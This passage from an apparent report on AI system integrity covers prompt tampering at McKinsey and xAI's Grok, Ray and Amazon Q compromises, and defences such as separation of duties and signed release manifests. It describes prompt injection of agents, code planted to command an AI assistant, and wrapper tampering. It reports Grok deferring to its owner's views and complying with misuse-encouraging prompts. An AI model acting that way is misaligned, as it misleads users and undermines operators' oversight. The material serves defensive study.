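CodeWall's statement that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is partly right. Changing a row in a database doesn't require installing new code or restarting a server, so security tools that watch only files and running programs would miss the change.

However, widely used databases can log every command that changes data, although an administrator may first have to switch this on. Developers can also set up a history table, where the database saves the old text and the time whenever someone edits a prompt. Either would have recorded the single command that CodeWall describes. Kiledjian calls the claim "too absolute" because detection depends on audit logging, version history and monitoring, which vary by company.

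Such a record would still have had gaps. The command would have come through Lilli's software, so the record would have listed that software's account as the author of the edit. To trace the edit further, investigators would have had to match its time with the web server's log, which for an endpoint without a login may show a network address but no user. An intruder who can write to the whole database might also erase the history table, so companies need to keep a tamper-evident copy elsewhere.

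Someone also has to look at the log. This is fairly easy for system prompts, because they change far less often than chat messages are sent. An automatic email to all prompt editors after every change would probably be enough for them to notice an edit that none of them had made.

McKinsey hasn't published what Lilli recorded, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim was true of Lilli, but it is wrong as a general statement about prompts in databases. The lack of public information also makes it hard to assess McKinsey's own conclusion that there was "no evidence" anyone read client data. Companies log reads less often than writes because reads are much more frequent, and the finding means little unless the system would have kept such evidence.

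### Ray, a tool never meant to face the internet

Ray is a popular open-source framework that spreads a computing job over a cluster of machines, and AI developers use it to train, tune and serve models. Its dashboard and job-submission service let people start jobs, and for most of Ray's history neither required a password. According to Ray's *Security* page, anyone who can connect to them can run any code on the cluster. On a tuning team's cluster, that could include code that edits a dataset, a reward function or a checkpoint.

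In November 2023 security researchers reported Ray's missing authentication as a vulnerability. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, replied in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it did not consider the lack of a login a vulnerability "or even a bug". It argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines from connecting. Anyscale feared that adding a login would give users a false sense of security, but promised to add one later. The US government's vulnerability database still marks the entry as disputed (NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*).

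Anyscale's argument makes sense as a description of Ray's design. Access controls on the dashboard do little to protect a cluster's users from each other, because Ray does not separate them once they are inside. But the argument relied on operators reading and following the instructions, and many did not. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that the security company Oligo had found a campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in which attackers had been exploiting exposed clusters for seven months. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign that Oligo found in November 2025. These attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from one machine to the rest of a cluster.

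The size of the problem is uncertain. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers in 2024, while an independent scan by Censys that March counted 315 affected hosts (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). By late 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at over 200,000 in one passage and over 230,000 in another. They add that some are honeypots, which researchers set up as bait, and that they have confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the number of victims can't be reliably estimated from the larger figures.

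The attackers mainly wanted computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency, but they also stole credentials and data. The campaigns are good evidence that criminals look for unprotected machine-learning tools. They are not evidence that anyone tampered with models, although the attackers had enough access to do so. The stolen credentials may also give access to other tuning interfaces.

Ray gained its first built-in authentication in version 2.52, two years after the dispute. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a secret token that every request must carry and wrote that it would be on by default, but the released version left it off. The security firm VulnCheck filed this as a separate vulnerability. The international catalogue of software flaws later withdrew the entry, partly because it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security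 model (OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025)).

Anyscale was still working on making the token the default in August 2026, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix a different Ray flaw that attackers were exploiting (The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*). According to Ray's documentation, the token is now required by default on local clusters from version 2.59 and on all clusters from version 2.61. Operators of older versions have to switch it on or upgrade.

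The token is a modest safeguard. Every machine and user in a cluster shares the same one, and it does not expire. It does not identify who sent a request, and anyone who has it can do everything. In the permission table's terms, Ray checks membership but has no roles. Ray's *Security* page therefore recommends separate clusters for work that needs isolation. If a provider tunes models for two customers on separate clusters, each with its own token, a stolen token gives access to only one customer's cluster.

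### The build token at Amazon

In July 2025 an outsider altered Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The outsider had obtained the credential of an AWS build service, which automatically turns source code into a finished product. AWS develops the assistant's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code in a public repository where anyone may propose a change. AWS (2025) explains that the build service could run these proposals automatically, and that a malicious one could extract the token the service used to access the repository.

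According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had an inappropriate scope, which let the outsider write to the repository. The next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included his code. The public vulnerability entry that Vulners reproduces describes code designed to call Amazon Q's command-line assistant, so the outsider was trying to give instructions to an AI tool on other people's computers. The code failed to run because of a syntax error, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

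Only the error in the intruder's code protected customers, because no safeguard at AWS stopped the release. In an early copy of the bulletin, AWS mentioned only an attempted modification and said the issue had not affected any end users. In the version of 25 July, AWS acknowledges that the malicious code went out with the extension. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and published a clean release. It now recommends that customers remove write permissions from build credentials unless those permissions are absolutely necessary, and that they don't automatically build code proposed by strangers.

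Well-chosen permissions are not enough if the software enforces looser ones. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed a related mistake in four other public repositories. AWS had restricted automatic builds to a list of trusted accounts, but the filter was written too loosely, and an outsider could get an account that passed it. Researchers from the security firm Wiz showed that they could add code to one of the repositories. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours and checked its other public repositories. Because it had kept logs, it could also conclude with some confidence that nobody else had used the gap.

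### AI agents that hold tuning credentials

An AI agent that edits prompts or starts fine-tuning jobs needs credentials too. Running it under its developer's account is easiest, but it then has all her permissions, including those its task doesn't require, and the logs record its actions as hers.

This is riskier than lending the account to a colleague, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged such attacks on two of its coding tools, which could run certain commands without asking a person to confirm. The software around an agent can also fail. In June 2026 AWS disclosed that a malicious project folder could make Amazon Q's supporting software run commands when a developer opened the folder. SC Media reported that the commands ran without the developer's consent and could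 expose her active cloud credentials, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that she first had to mark the folder as trusted. Either way, the harm would depend on what those credentials allowed.

An agent should therefore have its own identity, linked in the logs to the person who started it, and a narrower role than that person's. A tuning agent might read test results, propose prompt edits and start training jobs on approved data. It should not be able to deploy anything, change permissions or create credentials. Its token should cover one task and expire when the task ends.

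If several people use the same agent, it should take an action only when both it and the person asking have permission to do so. Otherwise an employee who isn't allowed to start a fine-tuning job could get the agent to start one.

The server has to enforce these limits, because a prompt injection may override an instruction in the agent's system prompt not to deploy. CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the security problems. That may well be true, but nothing on McKinsey's side is known to have made it stop.

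Agents can also work quickly and cheaply, as in the two-hour, $20 McKinsey case, so a token that lasts a working day may give a hijacked agent all the time it needs. Limits on spending and hourly requests would slow it down and give staff a chance to notice. The number of changes an agent may propose also needs a limit, even if it can't deploy them itself, because reviewers who receive two hundred prompt edits a day will start approving edits they haven't read.

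## Requiring a second approval, and the problem of insiders

Access control can't stop someone from misusing a permission she needs for her job. An employee who maintains prompts has to be able to edit them, and her login doesn't show whether her next edit will be sensible, mistaken or malicious. Many companies therefore require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. xAI required this kind of review for changes to Grok's prompts, but someone bypassed it in May 2025.

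### Grok in February, May and July 2025

In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. X users found the instruction because xAI had made Grok's system prompts public. According to Nolan, Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was never involved. He added that "the system is working as it should". That was true only of detection, because the public acted as the second reviewer and saw the change after it had reached users. The rest of the story, including Musk's lack of involvement, depends on Babuschkin's word.

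The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC got a similar answer when it tried the bot. The next day xAI announced that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

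xAI didn't explain how. An administrator may have switched the review off, a colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, or staff may have had another way to change the prompt that skipped review altogether. Each of these needs a different repair, so outsiders can't judge whether xAI's later measures addressed the actual weakness. They also have only xAI's statement as evidence that the edit was unauthorised.

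The company promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July changed code that fed into the bot and brought back a set of old instructions. After engineers experimented with the instructions, xAI concluded that several of them had made the bot go along with extremist posts in the same thread. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend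 people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human.

xAI did not claim that anyone had bypassed a review this time. On its account, the July failure was an accidental departure from the approved configuration. A second approver might not have prevented it, because someone reviewing the code update would normally see only the lines that had changed, and the old instructions may not have been among them.

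There are reasons to doubt that xAI's explanation is complete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, so people who followed the repository to check on Grok could not have seen the text that xAI blamed. In another post, Willison (2025) quoted Ian Bicking's comment that blaming a system prompt at all was credulous, since a small change to the prompt can't push other models into racism and Nazism.

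Bicking's objection is reasonable, but probably too strong. In the experiment described earlier, a few harmful examples in the input were enough to misalign many of a model's answers. Hostile posts in a thread could have a similar effect on a bot instructed to match their tone. Bicking may still be right that Grok's training left it unusually easy to influence. An outsider would need the July model and its full instructions to test that.

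### What became of the promises

xAI kept the promise to publish prompts for a while. It put the X bot's new prompt on GitHub after the July incident, and a few days later it published another correction there, which Willison (2025) linked to. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts.

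Publication then seems to have stopped. In September 2026, the company's GitHub account, now named SpaceXAI, listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, while other repositories had been updated that month. In the meantime, xAI had released at least one new model, Grok 4.20, which can run as several cooperating agents. This very likely required new instructions, so the public can probably no longer review every prompt change, despite xAI's promise that it could.

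Much less is public about the additional checks. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), members of Congress asked the company which checks it had introduced since May. xAI has since issued two versions of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which explains how it manages serious risks. The December 2025 version lists system prompts among the company's safeguards but does not describe any procedure for changing them (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version commits the company to least privilege, role-based access and regular access reviews, but again does not mention a review of prompt changes (xAI, 2026).

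The evidence on monitoring is mixed. By xAI's own timeline, the faulty July update went live at 11 p.m., and the company noticed bad replies the next morning. It disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, which would be about 3 p.m., so the bot kept running for at least three hours after someone had noticed. A team working through the night should have responded sooner, although the worst replies may not have started until daytime.

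IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* states that xAI did introduce 24-hour monitoring and extra review, but gives no evidence. It covers an August 2026 episode in which users put false accusations against Musk in their profiles and got Grok to repeat them. Someone deleted the posts quickly, which suggests that people were watching, but it doesn't show who they were or what they would do about a bad prompt.

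Who can edit Grok's prompt has become a more important question since 2025. In one of the tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an automated auditor gave models system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the rise to the new model's better obedience to system prompts in general. That improvement makes the model more useful to dishonest operators as well as honest ones. In a simpler test of single harmful requests, prompts of this kind had almost no effect, so the size of the problem depends on the setting.

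### How separation of duties works

Separation of duties means that different people propose, approve and carry out a change. A common way to enforce it for a system prompt is to keep the text in a code repository whose main branch is protected. A branch is a series of versions of the same files. The live service takes its prompt only from the main branch, and the repository's server rejects any change to that branch unless it meets certain conditions.

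Suppose Ana wants a shop's assistant to offer refunds for 60 days instead of 30. She edits a copy of the prompt and asks the server to merge it into the main branch. The server displays the old and new text side by side, runs the automatic tests and requires approval from someone other than Ana. Ben, whom the company lists as a prompt reviewer, reads and approves the change. The server then merges the version he read, and a deployment program loads it into the live service. Neither Ana nor Ben needs a password for the live service, so the company can withhold it and close one way around the review.

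Ana could still cheat if the company had set this up carelessly. She might add a sentence after Ben has approved, so the server should cancel an approval whenever the text changes. She could approve the request herself if she controls a second account, such as one belonging to an automated tool. She could also add a friend to the list of reviewers, unless changes to the list need approval too. And if anyone can edit the live prompt through a dashboard or directly in a database, as CodeWall claims was possible with Lilli, the approval rule covers only the copy in the protected branch.

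Banerjee and Aarne would apply the same principle to weights and data. They recommend having several people authorise a model's release, checking independently whether the released model matches the authorised checkpoint, and logging who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave. More than one person would also have to authorise changes to training datasets and to the programs that filter them. They suggest dividing the filtering work between teams so that no single insider knows how to get past every filter. They concede that this could make the filters worse and would give a lot of power to the few people who know the whole system.

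Banerjee and Aarne also warn that many of these measures slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Requiring a second approval delays changes to prompts much less than changes to training data. A prompt may change a few times a week, and a colleague can read each edit in minutes. A dataset may change all day, in files too large for anyone to read, so the second approver is mostly approving the process that produced it.

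### Emergencies and administrators

Every company sometimes needs to make a change faster than a reviewer can respond. If the rules don't allow for this, staff will find a way round them, and the workaround will still exist after the emergency. Most emergencies don't require new text, however. One person acting alone should be able to switch off a faulty bot or restore a previously approved version, because the possible damage from doing so is small compared with the damage from waiting.

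Publishing new text in an emergency is risky, but a company can let the engineer on duty do it alone if the system immediately notifies all the reviewers and removes the edit after, say, 24 hours unless one of them approves it. Automatic removal is more reliable than a promise to review the edit later, because people tend to forget such promises once the emergency is over. The company should also count its emergency edits, since several every week would mean that the emergency procedure has become routine.

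Administrators are a harder problem because they control the rule. On GitHub, the classic form of branch protection exempts administrators unless someone selects an option to include them. Even then, an administrator, or anyone who steals her password, can switch the protection off, merge an edit without a second approval and switch the protection back on within a minute.

The company can enforce the second-approval rule by requiring a second administrator to confirm any change to the protection settings. It should also send the record of such changes to a system that neither administrator can edit. Somebody at the company will always have enough access to rebuild the whole service without the rule, but doing that takes longer, usually involves other people and is much easier to notice than changing one setting.

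### How much a second approver adds

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful edits (an illustrative figure). If a second approver has the same miss rate and judges independently, both miss a harmful edit in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases.

Now suppose that the second approver sometimes sees the first approval and simply agrees. If p is the chance that one reviewer misses a harmful edit, and c is the share of cases in which the second just follows the first, the chance that both miss it is

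p × (c + (1 − c) × p)

| How often the second approver follows the first | Harmful edits that pass both | Compared with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 10 times fewer |
| In 20% of cases | 2.8% | 3.6 times fewer |
| In 50% of cases | 5.5% | 1.8 times fewer |
| Always | 10% | No improvement |

If the second reviewer copies the first one's decision in only one case out of five, nearly three times as many harmful edits get through as with independent reviewers. Two people can also make the same mistake without copying each other. They may rely on the same tests or the same AI-written summary of the edit, or share their team's assumptions. A company can reduce both problems by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has decided, and by choosing the second reviewer from another department.

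A shared manager can limit how much extra reviewers help. Suppose that in 5% of cases the harmful edit comes from a manager who can dismiss both reviewers and has told them to approve it. All of those edits pass. Of the other 95%, two independent reviewers miss 1%, so about 6% of harmful edits pass in total (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). A third reviewer reduces this to 5.1%, but adding more reviewers under the same manager can't bring it below 5%.

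### When the insider owns the company

At the top of a company, the manager with power over every reviewer is the owner or the chief executive. The objection that a second approval can't restrain such a person has three premises:

1. An approver restrains someone only if she is able to refuse and her refusal stands.
2. An owner or chief executive can dismiss an approver who refuses, or choose a more willing one.
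3. He can also change the approval rule, or order an administrator to switch it off.

It follows that an owner who is determined to change the model will succeed, with or without an approval.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of a founder who controls the company's shares, but less so of a hired chief executive whom a board can dismiss. Banerjee and Aarne support it by observing that senior leaders may influence the internal reviews meant to check them, and they cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of power without accountability. Staff at those companies did go along with serious wrongdoing, sometimes for years, but employees or outsiders also helped to expose all three.

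How far the third premise holds depends on how the company has built its systems. If one administrator can switch the rule off, the owner needs only that person to obey. If switching it off takes two administrators and leaves a record elsewhere, the owner needs more people to obey, and any of them might refuse, resign or talk.

So the objection is right that separation of duties won't prevent an owner from tampering with a prompt. But it does mean at least one other person has to know about the change, whereas an owner with his own administrator account can make it alone. That still has some value if the other person can tell somebody the owner doesn't control.

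None of the Grok incidents has been proven to involve an owner's interference. Babuschkin denied it for the February incident, and xAI has not named the person responsible for the May edit. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had a different kind of fault. According to the company's statement in Fortune (2025), when users asked the model "What do you think?", it reasoned that it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. If that account is right, the model deferred to its owner without being told to. An approval rule can't catch this, because there was no edit to approve. xAI corrected the fault by adding instructions to the prompt.

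One reply to the objection is that the company can publish its prompts, so that the owner would have to change them publicly. This worked in February but not in July, when the published text was incomplete. Willison suggested updating the repository automatically, instead of by hand, whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would prevent careless omissions, but an owner can still order staff to switch off the updates or stop publishing.

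Publication is also rare. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute examined in late 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their leading models. Anthropic's covered its own apps but not the API, and left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Users can ask a model for its prompt, but they can't rely on the answer. When Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, refused to give a user its prompt, Willison first took the refusal for deliberate secrecy. He later added that it might have been a display fault, or that the model might have found a different version's prompt through a web search. Even a complete and accurate prompt doesn't show what someone has trained into the weights.

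Outside auditors could see more than the public does. An auditor with permanent access to the deployment records could compare the live prompt with the approved one and check who approved it. xAI uses outside testers, but according to its system card for Grok 4.20, they tested the behaviour of an early version of the model. An owner can change the prompt after such a test. He can also end the contract of an auditor he dislikes, unless a law, a regulator or a major customer requires the audit. An auditor who reports only to the owner would have the same problem as a reviewer on his staff.

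The remaining reply is that employees can report what they have seen. In its December 2025 framework, xAI allowed staff to report breaches of the framework anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. The June 2026 version still lists employee reports as one way xAI learns about incidents, but it no longer includes the promise of protection. Laws may still protect these employees. But neither version describes a review of prompt changes, so an employee who reported that the owner had skipped one might not be reporting a breach of the framework.

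A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. In December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk and his companies over sexual images of real children that the state says Grok produced. The state also alleges that staff warnings were ignored (Vikram, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). The case concerns what Grok would generate for users, not tampering, and no court has yet tested the allegation. If it is true, internal reporting achieved little until an outside authority became involved.

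These replies don't restore the second approver's power to stop an owner, but they make it more likely that others find out, which deters a company whose customers can leave. They work best for the prompt of a public chatbot, because a change is hard to hide when the text is published and millions of people use the chatbot. They are much weaker for training data, which few people see, and for models that only a government or a single customer uses.

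### What existing rules ask for

An insider who tampers with a model may be committing a crime. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against computer intrusion, but they know of no case that has tested whether it covers an employee who subverts a model using authorized access. The law was even less intended to cover an owner who changes his own company's product.

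The best-known security standard for AI developers is about theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably prevent from stealing its weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Some of the measures also help against tampering, since people who can't reach the weights can't alter them. But a company could protect its weights to a very high level and still let a product manager rewrite the live prompt alone.

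The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on insiders. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to resist, including insiders. Its measures against insiders include background checks on people with access to the weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Developers also have to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to the measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, which could use it to establish what the company had declared. The measure does not require developers to say who may change the prompt afterwards.

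xAI's framework of June 2026 follows the chapter's terms, and its details illustrate how easily secrecy takes over. xAI names insiders and state-sponsored attackers in its security goal. But it describes its main protections for the model (encrypted weights, access by role and real-time monitoring) as ways to prevent unauthorised transfer, in other words theft. It bases its security on a US government standard, NIST 800-171, whose purpose is to keep sensitive government information confidential on contractors' computers. That standard does include separation of duties and limits on who may change a system, so a company that follows it closely gets some protection against tampering as well.

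Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The phrase "third parties" fits an outside attacker much better than an employee, and hardly fits an owner. The article also covers only high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, so it usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot like Grok.

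The article's obligations don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

California's law SB 53 instead requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety and cybersecurity policies, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, which also reports that xAI broke its policy almost as soon as it had published it. A law of this kind makes a company's promises binding but does not add to them, so it would probably not require xAI to review changes to its prompts.

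The US standards agency NIST has the most practical material. Its catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use, includes separation of duties and an optional control requiring two people to authorise a change to a system. In August 2025 NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to particular situations, such as using a chat assistant, fine-tuning a predictive model, running AI agents or developing a model. A company could use the overlays to choose controls, but not to determine which attackers it could then withstand, and private companies would be free to ignore them.

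Banerjee and Aarne claim that integrity has no equivalent to RAND's framework, nothing that "maps the threat landscape, defines security levels, or provides concrete defensive guidance". They are right about security levels, since none of these documents ranks companies by how well they resist tampering. They are also mostly right about threats. The EU code and Article 15 mention insiders, sabotage and poisoning, but neither describes how an attacker would proceed or covers threats from an owner.

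The claim about guidance is too strong. NIST's catalogue includes controls for separating duties and requiring two people for sensitive changes, and ETSI's requirements cover the documentation of prompts. A company that applied these to its prompts and reward functions would already be better protected than xAI apparently was in May 2025. It would still have to work out how to adapt them to AI, a gap that Banerjee and Aarne's proposal for voluntary NIST frameworks is meant to fill. The lack of levels matters most to customers. A bank choosing between two AI providers can ask how hard their models would be to steal and compare the answers on RAND's scale, but it has no common scale for how many dishonest employees it would take to change one.

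## Checking that the model and its settings are the approved ones

Approval rules protect a change only until reviewers approve it. The approved files then pass through storage, build programs and networks on their way to the machines that run the model, and anyone who can write to one of those places can swap a file without review. Each of those machines therefore needs its own way to check that the files it is about to load are the ones reviewers approved.

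### One release, five files

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples is about to publish release 41 of its assistant. The release consists of five files, and the release manager's computer calculates a hash of each (these hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Contents | Size | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A general model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 7c1e… |
| Adapter | Extra weights trained on the shop's past conversations | 80 MB | 05fa… |
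| System prompt | Tone, refund policy, topics to avoid | 6 KB | b93d… |
| Chat template | Rules for joining the prompt and the conversation into the single text that the model reads | 3 KB | e248… |
| Settings | Randomness, answer length, reasoning time | 1 KB | 41c7… |

The computer writes the five names and hashes into one short file, called a manifest, along with the product's name, the release number and an expiry date. The release manager signs the manifest with her secret key. This one signature protects all five files, because changing a file changes its hash, and updating the manifest to match makes the signature invalid.

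A serving machine checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the manifest is for the right product and hasn't expired. It then hashes the five files, compares the hashes with those listed in the manifest, and rejects any unlisted file. If a check fails, the machine keeps running the release it already has and alerts the staff, so that a damaged file doesn't take the assistant offline.

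The checks take little time. At 2 GB a second, hashing this release takes about eight seconds. A one-terabyte model would take over eight minutes, unless the machine hashes several parts at once.

When the check happens matters more than how long it takes. If the machine hashes a file and then reads it again to load it, an intruder can swap the file in between, so the machine should load the same copy that it hashed. A check at start-up also doesn't protect a prompt that the service reads from a database at every conversation, as Lilli apparently did. The service has to check such a prompt each time it reads it, which takes a tiny fraction of a second for a few kilobytes. Many prompts contain slots for the date or the customer's name, so the hash should cover the text before the service fills them in.

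### A changed character, an old release and a stolen key

Someone with access to the storage changes the refund period in the prompt from 30 days to 60. The serving machine refuses the altered prompt because its hash has changed. Although only one character is different, the new hash has no visible resemblance to the old one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added it begins with ef537f25. An intruder could get past this check only with a different text that has the same hash, and nobody has publicly produced two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

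A hash comparison shows only that a file changed, not what changed or whether the change matters. For example, a program that converts line endings while copying a text file changes the hash even though the words stay the same. Staff who see such false alarms every week may switch the check off, so the company should sign the files after every automatic conversion.

Suppose the intruder copies release 38, including its manifest, over release 41. Release 38 had a prompt with a known fault, but it was once approved, so every hash matches and the signature is valid. The machine can detect the swap only by comparing release numbers. If it has a record of already running release 41, it rejects release 38. A newly installed machine has no such record and has to get the current number from a central service, in a signed message that expires quickly. A shorter expiry time gives an intruder less time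 to reuse an old message, but it also shortens the time that new machines can still start after the central service fails.

Sometimes the company itself has to go back to an old version. To restore the files of release 40, the release manager signs a new manifest, numbered 42, that lists the old hashes. The machines accept it because its number is higher than the previous manifest's.

A single manifest also prevents an intruder from mixing signed files into a combination nobody has tested. If the five files were signed separately, an intruder could combine the current weights with a prompt from release 38, and every signature would still be valid.

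Someone who steals the signing key can get past all of these checks. The thief can write a bad prompt, list its hash in a manifest numbered 42 and sign the manifest, and every machine will accept the prompt. If the thief numbers the manifest 1,000,000 instead, the machines will also reject the company's own repairs as outdated until someone resets the machines. To make theft harder, the company can keep the key in a device that signs files but never releases the key, or require signatures from two people with separate keys.

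If its signing key is stolen, the company also has to decide which signatures it can still trust. Suppose it discovers on Friday that someone took the key on Monday. It wants to keep trusting what it signed before Monday, but the thief can put any date on a forged manifest. Without an independent record of when each signature appeared, the company can't be sure of any signature made with that key.

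### Sigstore and model signing

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, reduces this problem by avoiding long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer's computer signs the file and then discards the key. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log, which records that the signature appeared while the certificate was valid. The log contains the file's hash but not the file.

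A thief then has to take over the signer's account instead of stealing a key. He can still produce a valid signature, but it appears in the log under the victim's name, and she or an automatic monitor can find it by checking the log. Anyone with an account can sign, so a serving machine also has to check who signed the model. Otherwise it would accept a valid Sigstore signature that the thief made from his own account. Companies that don't want to reveal the timing of their releases can run a private copy of the service.

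The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with the company's own key. The chip maker NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year. Some publishers therefore sign their models, but this evidence does not show how many users check the signatures before loading a model.

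Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) write in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers routinely verify weights and program files. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that claims about a model's origin and training rarely have a cryptographic link to the model. Both can be right, since comparing a downloaded file with a published hash is easy and common, while producing a signed record of the file's origin takes more work. Neither paper gives figures for how often either happens.

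### A gate before each stage

A company that builds on other people's models needs to check more than its own signatures. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a program that inspects each model, adapter, dataset or software package before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment.

The supplier provides two sets of claims, and ties them to the exact file through its hash, so that nobody can attach a good record to a different model. Training claims describe how the supplier made the file:

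- the versions of the datasets and how the supplier sampled from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the versions of the other software involved
- a summary of the hyperparameters
- the type of processor and its drivers
- the run's start and end times, logs and output files

Release claims describe how to use the file safely. They cover its name and hash, its format, any code inside it, the results of security scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

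A signed training claim can list some entries, including the hyperparameters, only as hashes. This lets a supplier keep its settings secret and still show an auditor later that they match the claim. A signed claim can be false, so proving how a developer actually trained a model takes other methods.

The gate works in this order:

1. It checks the file's format and refuses to load it in any unsafe way. Some older formats for weights can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens the file, so this has to come before loading.
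2. It verifies Sigstore signatures and the signed training claims, if the supplier has provided them.
3. It scans the software packages and the file's contents for malicious code without running them.
4. For high-risk files, it can also use observations from a test run, for example whether the file tried to contact an outside server.

The gate then allows the file, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons. In the paper's one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that allows code to run during loading. The gate scans the model and quarantines it, with a note that the team should convert it to a safe format or get a signature. If a test run then shows suspicious activity, the gate blocks the model.

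The gate doesn't depend on every supplier signing its files, so it is usable today. But it would also quarantine many harmless models, and someone would have to spend time on them.

Tan and colleagues have not published results. In their four-page position paper, they plan to test three kinds of threat: a compromised software package modeled on a past attack on PyTorch (a popular machine-learning library), malicious files that earlier researchers collected from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule.

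A gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage by this measure, so the plan also counts false alarms on clean files, exceptions to the rules and delays. The plan doesn't address a weakness in its backdoor test. The test uses models with insufficient records of their origin, so the gate may stop them for that reason, regardless of the backdoor. A harder test would use an insider's model with a backdoor and a full set of valid signatures, which the gate would probably let through.

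### Why signing only the weights leaves a gap

If the shop had signed only the 16 GB of weights, the signature would have covered more than 99% of the release by size but not the prompt, the template or the settings, which are the easiest parts to change.

Arif and colleagues studied this gap in wrappers and configuration files. A wrapper is a program file that assembles the text for the model and processes its answer before the user sees it. Configuration files hold the values that the wrapper uses. The researchers changed only these files, leaving the weights, training data and prompts alone, and could reliably alter the answers that users saw. They tested the approach on fifteen models, including some available only through a company's API.

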